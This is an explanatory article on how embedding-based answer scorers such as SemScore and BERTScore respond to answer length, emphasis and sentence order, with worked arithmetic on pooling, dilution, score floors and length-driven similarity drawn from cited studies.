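# How length, emphasis and sentence order affect embedding-based scoring of answers

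## How are answers scored with embeddings?

Embedding-based scoring grades free-text answers automatically. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models, usually includes a reference answer that counts as correct for each question. A neural network converts the model's answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the grade measures how close the two lists are. Researchers use this method because people and models can word the same correct answer in many ways. However, the grade also depends on things that have little to do with correctness, such as the answer's length, emphasis and sentence order.

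The table gives a reference answer to the question "When and why did the warship Vasa sink?" and three other answers that any human marker would accept.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The Vasa sank in 1628. It was top-heavy, and a gust of wind tipped it over. | 16 |
| Longer | The warship Vasa sank in the year 1628. The ship was top-heavy, meaning that too much of its weight sat high up, and when a gust of wind caught it, the wind tipped it over. | 35 |
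| Different emphasis | The Vasa sank in 1628. It was top-heavy, so top-heavy that a gust tipped it over. | 16 |
| Different order | It was top-heavy, and a gust of wind tipped it over. The Vasa sank in 1628. | 16 |

All three are meaning-preserving rewrites, which keep the facts and change only the presentation. The first adds verbosity, which here means length beyond what the facts in the reference answer need. The second changes the emphasis, which is how an answer divides space, repetition and prominence among its points. The third swaps two sentences.

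Exact matching, the simplest automatic grader, compares the two texts character by character and gives all three answers zero. In *A-VERT*, Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025) note that if the stored answer is "A" and a model writes "The answer to this question is A", exact matching marks it wrong. The method is still common. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact matching is reasonable for multiple-choice letters and single numbers, but 46.4% of the benchmarks also included free responses.

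A more lenient method counts shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the answer, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Of the Vasa answers, the one with a different order scores 1.00, the one with different emphasis 0.81 and the longer one 0.63. An answer that copies the reference but puts the sinking in 1728 scores 0.94, higher than two of the correct answers. Counting shared words also misses synonyms. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon region, where the reference answer is "40,000" and the predicted answer is "tens of thousands". The two share no words and score zero, but human judges rated their similarity at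 0.50. Embeddings are an attempt to compare the meanings of answers instead of their spellings.

### From text to a number

The grading program first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network called an encoder then computes an embedding for each token, which is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents the token in its context. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent encoder from Google, which passes the tokens through 24 layers and produces 768 numbers for each. Each token's vector depends on the words before and after it, so "gust" gets slightly different vectors in different versions of the Vasa answer.

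A 35-word answer now has more vectors than a 16-word one, and the program needs one vector for each text. Pooling is the step that gets there. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. For a text with n tokens and token vectors x₁ to xₙ, *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) gives it as

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

Averaging the token vectors discards how they are spread around their mean, so two texts with quite different token vectors can have the same embedding. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. If swapping two sentences changes a mean-pooled embedding, the change must come from the encoder, which computes different token vectors when the words are in different positions.

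First-token pooling keeps only the vector of the first token. In many encoders that token is a special marker, and training makes the network gather information in its vector. Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of the last token. It suits encoders built from ordinary text-generating models, which process text from left to right, because only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

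No pooling method is best in every setting. Schechter Vera and colleagues got their best average results with mean pooling. *ReverseEOL* (2026) reports the best results with the last token, when the prompt tells a text-generating model to condense the text into one word.

The last step is to compare the two pooled vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

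$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the reference answer is a single token with the vector (3, 4), and the model's answer has two tokens, (6, 2) and (2, 4). Mean pooling averages the answer's vectors to (4, 3), so its cosine with the reference is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. With the same encoder and texts, first-token pooling would keep (6, 2) and give 0.82, while last-token pooling would keep (2, 4) and give 0.98. Doubling the pooled vector to (8, 6) leaves the cosine at 0.96 because cosine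 depends only on direction. A longer answer therefore changes its score only if it changes the direction of the pooled vector.

Many users want to label each answer correct or incorrect, so they set a threshold and count an answer as correct if its score is at or above it. Aguirre and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to choose the threshold. Their scorer avoids this problem by also embedding some wrong answers and accepting a response if it is closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones. This method works only if the benchmark supplies wrong answers.

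### One vector for the whole text

The procedure above, which uses one pooled vector per text, is the more common of the two main kinds of embedding score. *SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) gave it a name and a standard form. SemScore embeds the answer and the reference answer separately with all-mpnet-base-v2, an encoder fine-tuned on a billion sentence pairs, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

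The SemScore paper tests the metric against human ratings of 12 language models on 252 instructions. It ranks the models by average human rating and by average SemScore, then compares the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between orderings that is 1 when they are identical. SemScore reached 0.879, slightly higher than the eight other metrics tested. The paper also compares two pooling methods, using a different encoder that had not been trained for whole sentences. Mean pooling gave a tau of 0.870 and first-token pooling gave 0.756.

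These numbers are good, but they are averages over hundreds of answers, and single answers are harder to score. In *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues compared 2,273 student answers to 80 questions from an introductory computing course with the reference answers. Across four encoders, the correlation between cosine similarity and the human grade was only 0.48 to 0.54, partly because so many students got full marks that the grades varied little. The relation between similarity and grade also differed so much from question to question that a single pass threshold for a whole exam would have worked badly, and the researchers instead fitted a separate curve for each question from 15 answers graded by hand.

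Averaging cancels random errors on single answers, but not systematic ones. If one model is wordy in every answer and the scorer penalises wordiness, the error has the same sign for all 252 answers and remains in the average.

The method is in everyday use. OpenAI offers developers a text-similarity grader with a cosine option, which uses its text-embedding-3-large encoder and lets developers set the pass threshold. Ragas, a software library for testing language-model applications, has a *Semantic Similarity* metric that is also the cosine between two embeddings. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) averages SemScore into the question-answering marks of a German public-sector benchmark.

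A third tool, the *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* in LlamaIndex, a library for building applications on language models, has worked examples in its documentation. The reference answer is four sentences about the colour of the sky, covering the time of day, the weather and the scattering of sunlight. The answer "The sky is typically blue" leaves out nearly all of this, but it scores 0.875 and passes the default threshold of 0.8. A reply that only apologises for not having enough context to answer scores 0.722 and fails.

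Both verdicts are correct, but the margin is small. A reply with no information about the sky scores 0.15 below an acceptable answer, and the threshold falls almost exactly midway between them. The evaluator also compares the answer only with the reference answer, not with the question, so the score does not reflect whether the question asked for the omitted information.

In the last example, the reference answer is "The sky is blue." and the answer is "The sky is yellow." The answer scores 0.918, which passes the threshold of 0.6 and would also have passed at 0.8. This example uses a different encoder, so the 0.918 and the earlier 0.875 are not strictly on the same scale. The documentation warns that a high score does not guarantee a correct answer, and explains that the measure mainly captures relevance. Both sentences here are about the sky and its colour.

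This is hard to reconcile with Aynetdinov and Akbik's description of their scale, in which negative values mean two texts are opposite in meaning. Opposite statements usually share their topic and most of their words. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of evaluation metrics that a sentence and its negation may get similar embeddings.

### Token by token

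The other main kind of embedding score skips pooling and compares the tokens directly. The standard example is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, developed for machine translation and image captions. Its program computes the cosine similarity of every token in the answer with every token in the reference answer and keeps the best match for each. Write r₁ to rₘ for the token vectors of the reference answer and a₁ to aₙ for those of the model's answer. Then

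$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{1 \le j \le n}\cos(r_i, a_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{1 \le i \le m}\cos(r_i, a_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, R, is the average similarity between each token in the reference answer and its closest match in the model's answer. Precision, P, is the same average taken over the tokens in the model's answer, each matched to the closest token in the reference.

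Suppose the reference answer has two tokens and the model's answer has three. The first reference token has similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 with the three answer tokens, and the second has 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. Recall is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. Precision is the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which is 0.77. It is lower than recall because the third answer token has no close match. F1 is 0.81. Two tokens can have the same best match, as the second and third answer tokens do here. The formulas have no term for position, so word order can affect the score only through the encoder, as with mean pooling.

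Normally every token counts equally, so "the" counts as much as "1628". Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting, inverse document frequency, which gives more weight to tokens that appear in fewer reference sentences. With this weighting, a date would count more than "the".

Raw BERTScores crowd together near the top of the scale. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues paired up random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and encoder, and took the average score of those pairs as a baseline b. A raw score x then becomes

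$$\frac{x-b}{1-b}$$

When b is 0.817, a raw score of 0.866 becomes 0.27, and a difference of one raw point becomes about five and a half points. Because the formula applies to every score in the same way, it cannot change which of two models scores higher. Zhang and colleagues say this too, and explain that they meant the formula only to make the numbers easier to read.

Both kinds of embedding score encode the two texts separately. Semantic Answer Similarity, developed by Risch and colleagues, instead uses a cross-encoder, which joins the answer and the reference answer with a separator token and runs them through one network that outputs a similarity. In their tests, this usually agreed better with human judges than comparing separate embeddings did, but a benchmark that uses it cannot embed each reference answer once and reuse it for every model.

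### Why unrelated texts can score high

Zhang and colleagues suspected that raw scores were crowded together because of the geometry of the embeddings. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, had measured that geometry in three language models. If embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, random pairs would have an average cosine similarity of 0. In GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, the average for randomly chosen words was roughly 0.6 in the second to eighth layers and close to 1 in the last. This crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone of directions, which gives even unrelated texts high cosine similarity, is called anisotropy.

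Ethayarajh measured single words, in models not trained to compare texts. Training can widen the cone. For example, Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma with a penalty that grows with the squared similarity of different texts in the same batch, which pushes the embeddings of unrelated texts apart. The amount of crowding therefore depends on the encoder, and a score of 0.85 means little unless we know how unrelated texts score with the same encoder.

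That number is the score floor, the average score that unrelated pairs of answer and reference receive from the same scorer. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured it in *RECOM* on 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They had five language models answer each question and scored the answers against the replies people had posted. Then they shuffled the answers, so that each was paired with replies to a different question, and scored them again.

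| Scorer | Answers to the right question | Shuffled answers (score floor) |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3–86.6 | 84.3 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8–26.6 | 13.8 |
| Cosine similarity, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |

The scores are percentages, and the ranges cover the five models. Raw scores can be misleading unless compared with what the same metric gives an answer to the wrong question. A raw BERTScore of 86 is at most a couple of points above that baseline, while a cosine of 29 is about 24 points above it. AskReddit replies are opinions and jokes as often as facts, so even a good answer is unlikely to be close to all of them, and scores on a factual benchmark would differ.

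Rescaling did not bring the floor down to zero here, probably because Krishnappa and colleagues kept the best BERTScore over all the replies to a question, typically 14, whereas the baseline b comes from single random pairs. With that many replies, even a misplaced answer will resemble one of them a little. Benchmark designers therefore need to measure the floor with their own questions and their own way of combining scores instead of relying on a published b.

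### What a good scorer has to do

A score well above the floor shows that the answer is related to the reference answer. Whether it also shows that the answer is correct is a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a score measures what its users take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the original formulation of construct validity to two criteria, convergent and discriminant validity. Bean and colleagues explain that a test's results should correlate with tests of similar things and only with those. A measure of correctness that also correlates with verbosity fails the discriminant criterion.

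An answer scorer should give the same score when only the presentation changes and a different score when a fact changes. The three rewrites of the Vasa answer should score alike, and the version with 1728 should score clearly lower. Exact matching always catches the changed fact, but it also rejects answers that are only worded differently. A program that gave every answer 0.9 would ignore presentation but miss every changed fact. In LlamaIndex's yellow sky example, the score also fails to reflect a changed fact.

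How much a score drops for added length matters only in comparison with how much it drops for a factual error. If the longer Vasa answer lost 0.05 and the answer with the wrong century lost 0.02, no threshold could accept the first and reject the second. Mean pooling could cause this problem, because changing 1628 to 1728 replaces only one word in sixteen and leaves most of the average as it was, while more than half of the words in the longer answer are new.

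## Why does adding correct text to an answer change its score?

A pooled embedding represents a whole text with one direction. When a model adds a correct sentence to its answer, that direction turns towards the new sentence and away from the old ones. This drift, called dilution, can lower the score even when the answer contains the reference answer word for word.

### How averaging dilutes a sentence

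In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out the size of the drift for an idealised encoder. Suppose a text has k sentences with embeddings v₁ to vₖ, each scaled to length 1, and the text's embedding μ is their plain average. Let C be the average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of different sentences. C measures how varied the sentences are, and is 0 when they all have the same embedding.

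The cosine between one sentence's vector vᵢ and the whole text's averaged vector μ is vᵢ·μ/‖μ‖. Since the vᵢ average to μ, the average cosine over all the sentences is μ·μ/‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖, the length of the averaged vector. That length is below 1 whenever the sentence vectors point in different directions, because they partly cancel.

To find out how far below, expand ‖μ‖² into its k² products of sentence pairs. In k of them a sentence meets itself, and the product is 1. The other k(k − 1) products average 1 − C. Therefore

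$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = \frac{k + k(k-1)(1-C)}{k^2} = 1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C$$

and the average cosine is

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

This is Theorem 1 in the paper with the sign changed. The more varied a text's sentences are, the further its embedding is, on average, from the embedding of each sentence.

Suppose the reference answer is a single sentence, and the model's answer contains this sentence along with others. If every pair of sentences in the model's answer has a cosine of 0.5, then C is 0.5 and every sentence is equally close to the average, so the formula gives the score itself.

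| Sentences in the answer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The 0.5 is only for illustration, but the shape of the decline doesn't depend on it. The first extra sentence lowers the score by 0.13, the next two lower it by another 0.08 in total, and the six after that by another 0.05. A model that adds one sentence of background to every answer therefore loses almost half of what it would lose with unlimited padding.

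Added text also lowers the score more when the reference answer is short. If the reference consists of m of the answer's k sentences, the same arithmetic gives a score of ‖μₖ‖/‖μₘ‖, where each subscript is the number of sentences averaged. An answer twice as long as its reference then scores 0.87 if the reference has one sentence, 0.91 if it has two and 0.96 if it has five.

Many benchmarks have very short reference answers. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, gave 12 language models 1,024 questions from each of five question-answering datasets. In TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged 4 tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the shortest responses, averaging 13 tokens, and Phi-3-mini gave the longest, averaging about 1,670. In MS-MARCO, a set of questions typed into the search engine Bing, the references averaged 23 tokens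 and every model averaged at least 40. *SMILE* (2025), which proposes a different scorer, lists this gap between wordy responses and terse references as one of the two main weaknesses of embedding scores.

How much an answer's score drops also depends on how far apart the encoder places different sentences. Gao and colleagues measured C for sentences from 5,000 Wikipedia articles with five encoders. The table gives the formula's results for their values, assuming a four-sentence answer and a reference answer identical to one of those sentences.

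| Encoder | Average cosine of two Wikipedia sentences | Predicted score | Share of the range lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.10 | 0.57 | 48% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 48% |
| bge-large | 0.36 | 0.72 | 44% |
| e5-large | 0.71 | 0.88 | 40% |
| gte-large | 0.74 | 0.90 | 40% |

The first two are the encoders in OpenAI's text-similarity grader and in SemScore. Their scores fall far more than gte-large's, which falls by only 0.10. But two random sentences already score 0.74 with gte-large, so its usable range runs from 0.74 to 1.00, and a fall of 0.10 is 40% of that range. As a share of usable range, the falls are similar for all five encoders. Real answers should lose less than the table suggests, because the sentences of one answer share a subject and so have more similar embeddings than random sentences from an encyclopedia.

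### How well the formula fits real encoders

The derivation assumes that the encoder embeds each sentence separately and then averages the results with equal weights. Real encoders process the whole text at once, so each sentence's vectors depend on the sentences around it. Mean pooling also weights every token equally, so longer sentences get more weight. If the one added sentence is four times as long as the sentence that matches the reference, and their cosine is again 0.5, the score is about 0.65 instead of 0.87. The formula is even less exact for first-token pooling, because the network determines how much weight each token gets. Gao and colleagues call their account an approximation that leaves out several of the network's operations.

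They therefore tested it on real encoders. They drew 600 groups of ten sentences from abstracts of scientific papers. A third of the groups were consecutive sentences, a third came from different places in one document, and a third came from anywhere in the collection. They joined each group into one text, embedded it with bge-large, and compared the result with the embeddings of the ten separate sentences. The more varied the sentences were, the further the joined text's embedding lay from theirs. The Spearman rank correlation between variety and distance, which would be 1 if the groups had the same order on both measures, was 0.88. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 across five encoders and five collections of text.

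That is good evidence that variety causes dilution in practice. It is weaker evidence for the sizes in the tables above, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the cases. Every group had ten sentences, so the test didn't measure how the score falls as an answer grows from one sentence to two or four.

A second experiment in the same paper separates the effect of length from that of variety, using similarities between search queries and documents. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 sentences as queries and looked for the closest text in altered versions of the collection. When they repeated every sentence ten times, the closest text was almost always the query's own sentence, repeated. When they instead joined every sentence to the one that followed it, the search found the text that began with the query about 72% of the time. When they joined it to the next nine, that fell to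 about 42%. The design exaggerates the damage, because in the ten-sentence version nine other texts usually contain the query too, and finding one of those counts as a failure. Still, the repeated texts were just as long as the ten-sentence ones, and repetition barely affected the search. The formula predicts this, because C is 0 when all the sentences are the same.

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, provides measurements for checking the size of this effect. Foland had a language model summarise 456 paragraphs in three rounds, each summarising the output of the last, and measured the cosine between each summary and the original paragraph. Each halving of the length multiplied the cosine by about 0.86 with one small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the fitted value implies a factor of about 0.89. The original paragraph is like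 a long answer that contains everything in a short reference answer and more. At 0.86 per doubling, two doublings of length would lower the score to about 0.74, against 0.79 in the worked example. The two scores are close partly by luck, because the pairwise cosine in the example didn't have to be 0.5.

A summary leaves facts out, so it differs from the full text in content as well as length. Foland also had a model write four concise and four wordy paraphrases of each of 490 paragraphs, and checked them all by hand. The paraphrases typically had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the originals. Similarity stayed flat while the lengths were similar and fell when they differed greatly. This test comes closer to isolating verbosity, and the effect is much milder than for text with new content.

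The paraphrases lose some similarity either because very long and very short ones differ slightly in meaning or because the embedding records length directly. Foland correlated each number in the embeddings with relative length, found no correlation above 0.45, and concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift the cosine much. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, while chance would produce only about 0.02 with 4,410 texts, or less than 0.05 if we count just the 490 original paragraphs. Many of the numbers in the embedding therefore carry some information about length, and hundreds of small effects can add up to a larger change in the cosine.

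### Extra tokens in BERTScore

BERTScore has no pooled vector, so added text lowers it through precision instead. Every extra token counts towards precision, and those without a close match in the reference answer reduce it.

In another hypothetical example, the reference answer has 10 tokens. The model's answer has 10 tokens that match them at 0.95, plus 20 extra tokens whose best matches average 0.80.

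$$P = \frac{10 \times 0.95 + 20 \times 0.80}{30} = 0.85 \qquad R = 0.95 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.85 \times 0.95}{0.85 + 0.95} \approx 0.90$$

Without the extra tokens, precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.95. If the answer kept growing in the same way, precision would approach 0.80 and F1 would approach 0.87.

Anisotropy keeps similarity high even for poor matches, so tokens with no counterpart in the reference can still have a similarity of 0.80. The loss therefore looks small on the raw scale. Rescaling with the baseline of 0.817 from the earlier example turns the fall from 0.95 to 0.90 into a fall from 0.73 to 0.44.

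Adding correct text hardly changes recall. If the token vectors stayed fixed, extra text could raise recall but not lower it, because each token in the reference would have more candidates to match. In practice, the vectors shift slightly with the surrounding text. A benchmark could remove the length penalty by reporting recall alone, but that would reward a model for listing every year from 1600 to 1700 when asked when the Vasa sank. Foland makes the same objection to recall as a measure of summaries, since a writer can raise it by writing more.

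The optional weighting by inverse document frequency changes which extra words lower the score most. Zhang and colleagues compute the weights from the reference answers of the whole test set and smooth them so that words found in none of these answers also get a weight, the highest of all. Padding made of common words then lowers precision only slightly, while a new name or date that no reference answer mentions lowers it much more. The weighting can therefore increase the penalty for adding true facts.

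### Correct answers of different lengths

The arithmetic explains how added text can lower a score, and tests on real answers show whether it does. One such test uses answers at the natural extremes of length, very short and very long. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) studies methods that estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and checking whether they agree. These methods need a program that can recognise the same answer in a short and a long form.

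Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question in a large set and kept the ones labelled correct. They paired the shortest with the longest, which gave 1,000 pairs. In their example, which asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the shortest answer is "Charles Darwin." and the longest is a full sentence that also gives the publication year, 1859.

An entailment model, which estimates the probability that one statement follows from another, gave the pairs a score of 0.291 averaged over both directions, although both answers in every pair state the fact that the question asks for. This score is a probability, not a cosine similarity, so it can't be compared with the embedding scores above.

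Hoche and colleagues explain that the extra detail blocks entailment in one direction. For example, the name "Charles Darwin" doesn't imply that the book came out in 1859. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the model had reliably found that the long answers implied the short ones, that direction alone would have brought the average to about 0.5. The model must often have missed the entailment from long answer to short. A likely reason is that such models learn from complete sentences, while the shortest answer is often a bare name.

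For these pairs, the paper reports cosines only from an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained for the purpose, and they averaged 0.801. This encoder processes the question together with each answer, and it was trained to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones farther away. On a separate set of pairs, in which the two answers contradict each other on the key fact, its cosines averaged 0.45. It therefore tolerates differences in length fairly well, but an ordinary encoder has had no such training.

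The paper does test an ordinary encoder on a related comparison, between a correct full sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris.", and the dataset's reference answer, which is only a word or short phrase, such as "Paris". Across 1,000 such pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.362. The added words in the example only repeat the question, so they don't make the answer worse. The encoder specially trained to reduce this problem averaged 0.574, which closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score.

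Paragraph-length answers show the same tendency. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 such answers from seven language models to questions from three datasets, then sorted them by length into five groups of equal size. BERTScore tended to fall as the answers got longer, and so did ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

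Xian and colleagues compared answers as the models wrote them, so length was not the only difference between the groups. Longer answers may contain more errors, and some of the seven models may write both longer and worse answers. The decline is consistent with how precision is calculated, but the study can't show how much of it comes from length itself.

The comparison with LLM judges (language models prompted to grade answers) makes it less likely that a fall in quality fully explains the lower scores. On two of the datasets, scores from Claude 3.5 rose with length, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave fewer very low scores to long answers. Human raters did not show this tendency to avoid very low scores for long answers. A benchmark that replaces BERTScore with an LLM judge may therefore start rewarding length instead of penalizing it.

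### Which added text deserves a penalty?

"Added text" can mean several kinds of content. Poddar and colleagues read 300 answers from language models and sorted their content into six kinds: the minimal answer, additional helpful information, explanation, conversational phrases, redundant information and irrelevant information. They then labelled 500 more answers. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text, additional information about 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanation 11.5%, conversational phrases 5% and redundant information the remaining few per cent. The annotators disagreed most about what was redundant, so that share is the least certain. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may divide their answers differently.

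Extra text can be filler, restatement or additional true facts. The table shows the reference answer about the Vasa with one of each added, and the effects that the arithmetic above predicts.

| Kind of added text | Example | Cosine of pooled embeddings | BERTScore precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | "Great question! I hope that helps." | Falls | Falls |
| Restatement | "So the Vasa sank in 1628 because a gust tipped the top-heavy ship over." | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
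| Additional true fact | "Salvagers raised the wreck in 1961." | Falls | Falls |

Restating a point lowers an answer's score little because the restatement's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the rest of the answer, and its tokens match the reference about as well as the originals did. A new fact's embedding points in a different direction, so adding the fact lowers the score even when it is true and useful. Neither method can distinguish a useful fact from small talk, and the fact may well lower the score more if it is longer than the small talk.

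*Beyond Correctness* (2026), which grades how models behave when they respond, deliberately penalises needless repetition as a separate fault. One of its examples is an answer that gives a painting's title and artist in a heading and then repeats both in a list. It does not penalise a single closing sentence that restates the result of a derivation, or limited repetition for emphasis. An embedding score would barely distinguish these cases.

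Filler is also a reasonable target to penalise, because it takes the reader's time without informing them. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures it by counting the characters in an answer beyond a baseline, which is the shortest answer to the question that is still correct and clear. This doesn't require comparing meanings. The paper notes that a measure without such a baseline would also penalise necessary content. The count doesn't distinguish extra facts from extra pleasantries, so it suits questions for which a brief answer is plainly best.

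Additional true facts are the hardest kind of added text to score. Someone who asks only when the Vasa sank may not want the history of its salvage, and every further claim could be wrong. But a student might welcome that history, and when the question asks why the ship sank, the explanation is part of the answer. Xian and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for the amount of relevant information, so that redundant text lowers a score and meaningful additions raise it. Their human raters also judged correctness and informativeness separately, which seems the better model for a benchmark. Concision can then have its own score, and none of the three kinds of added text lowers the correctness score as long as it is true.

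When a score mixes length with correctness, it is hard to tell whether a change has improved a model's answers. Poddar and colleagues found that telling models to give only the minimal answer shortened their responses by up to 88% and improved their quality. They measured quality with the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which loses precision with every extra word, as BERTScore does. Some of the improvement would have appeared even if the shorter answers had been no more correct than the long ones.

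## Can length alone make two texts look more alike?

Adding text to an answer moves it away from a short reference answer. But when both texts are long, their cosine similarity can rise even if they have little in common. The evidence for this comes from experiments that compare texts such as Reddit comments with each other, rather than answers with reference answers. These experiments matter for scoring because they show how the score floor, the average score of unrelated pairs, changes with length.

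### The same comments at five lengths

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. At each length, they embedded all the comments with each of three encoders and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Two of the encoders, BGE and mpnet, were trained to compare texts, and SemScore uses mpnet. The third, DeBERTa-v3, is a general language model without that training, and they averaged its token vectors.

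| Encoder | Mean cosine as comments grow from 10 to 150 words | Mean cosine of random pairs in the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Rises from 0.904 to 0.968 | 0.924 |
| BGE | Rises from 0.452 to 0.612 | 0.520 |
| mpnet | Stays between 0.125 and 0.151 | 0.111 |

The rise is largest for BGE, so training an encoder to compare sentences doesn't reliably prevent it. Comments that people wrote at different lengths show the same pattern. With DeBERTa, random pairs had an average similarity of 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120.

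Liu and Shu's experiment shows that longer texts have more similar embeddings, but it can't separate the effect of the number of words from the effect of the variety of what they express. Liu and Shu describe the content as fixed, and the authors and topics are, but 150 words of a comment contain more points than its first ten.

The reason that a small shift can affect every pair lies in the arithmetic of averages. If a group has n embeddings x₁ to xₙ, each of length 1, and their sum is s, then the mean cosine over all pairs is

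$$H = \frac{s\cdot s - n}{n(n-1)}$$

For a large group, H is almost exactly the squared length of the group's mean vector. Anything that all the embeddings share therefore raises H, even if it is unrelated to meaning. In DeBERTa and BGE, longer comments lay closer to the mean direction of the whole collection. One direction accounted for 99.9% of the mean similarity in DeBERTa and 99.4% in BGE, and similarity along that direction rose with comment length.

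### A trend made mostly of length

Liu had earlier used the DeBERTa measure to study two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Liu reported that after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, conservatives' comments became more alike than their earlier trend predicted, by 0.0081. Liberals' comments changed far less. But cutting the same comments to different lengths changed the measure by 0.064, about eight times as much.

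The conservatives' comments also got shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stayed at about that length. Their measured similarity fell as the comments shrank and levelled off when their length did. A statistical model that compared the later similarity with a continuation of the earlier decline therefore showed an increase, although the similarity had only stopped falling.

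To find out how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu ran a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from all groups and months, which discarded the original's topic, politics, date and author. They repeated the original analysis on fifty such sets. The difference between the two groups' shifts was 0.0089 with the real comments and 0.0072 on average with the replacements, so length alone reproduced 81% of it.

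The replacements were still real comments, and short ones may differ from long ones in content. Liu and Shu therefore ran a simulation with a single pool of 8,000 long comments, which they cut to match the lengths found in each group and month. This reproduced 78% of the difference with DeBERTa, 96% with BGE, and all of it with mpnet, although the mpnet difference was only 0.003. When they compared only comments of similar length, the DeBERTa difference fell by almost three quarters, and the rest could be due to chance.

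The second dataset, 575,000 answers to questions on eight Stack Exchange sites, is closer to benchmark material. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, answers seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, by 1.6 standard deviations of the monthly figures. The placebo rose more, by 1.9 and 2.1. The average answer had grown from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, so a modest increase in length was enough to produce a false finding.

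The effect of length also varied between the two datasets. BGE's similarity scores depended strongly on length on Reddit but hardly at all on Stack Exchange. With mpnet, similarity fell as answers grew to about 40 words. A benchmark therefore can't use a length correction derived from other texts, even with the same encoder.

### Why subtracting the mean can backfire

Liu and Shu found that the effect of length remained after they applied a common method for removing a shared direction from embeddings. The method subtracts the mean vector of the whole collection from every embedding and then rescales each result to a vector length of 1. For their shortened comments, the DeBERTa similarity after this step was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

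Liu and Shu also found that subtracting the mean and renormalising can reverse a real effect. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some people wrote short stories after seeing an idea from a language model and others wrote without help. The stories of people who saw one such idea were more alike than the unaided ones, and Liu and Shu confirmed this on the original 293 stories with all three encoders. After the adjustment, the same stories scored as less alike than the unaided ones on all three.

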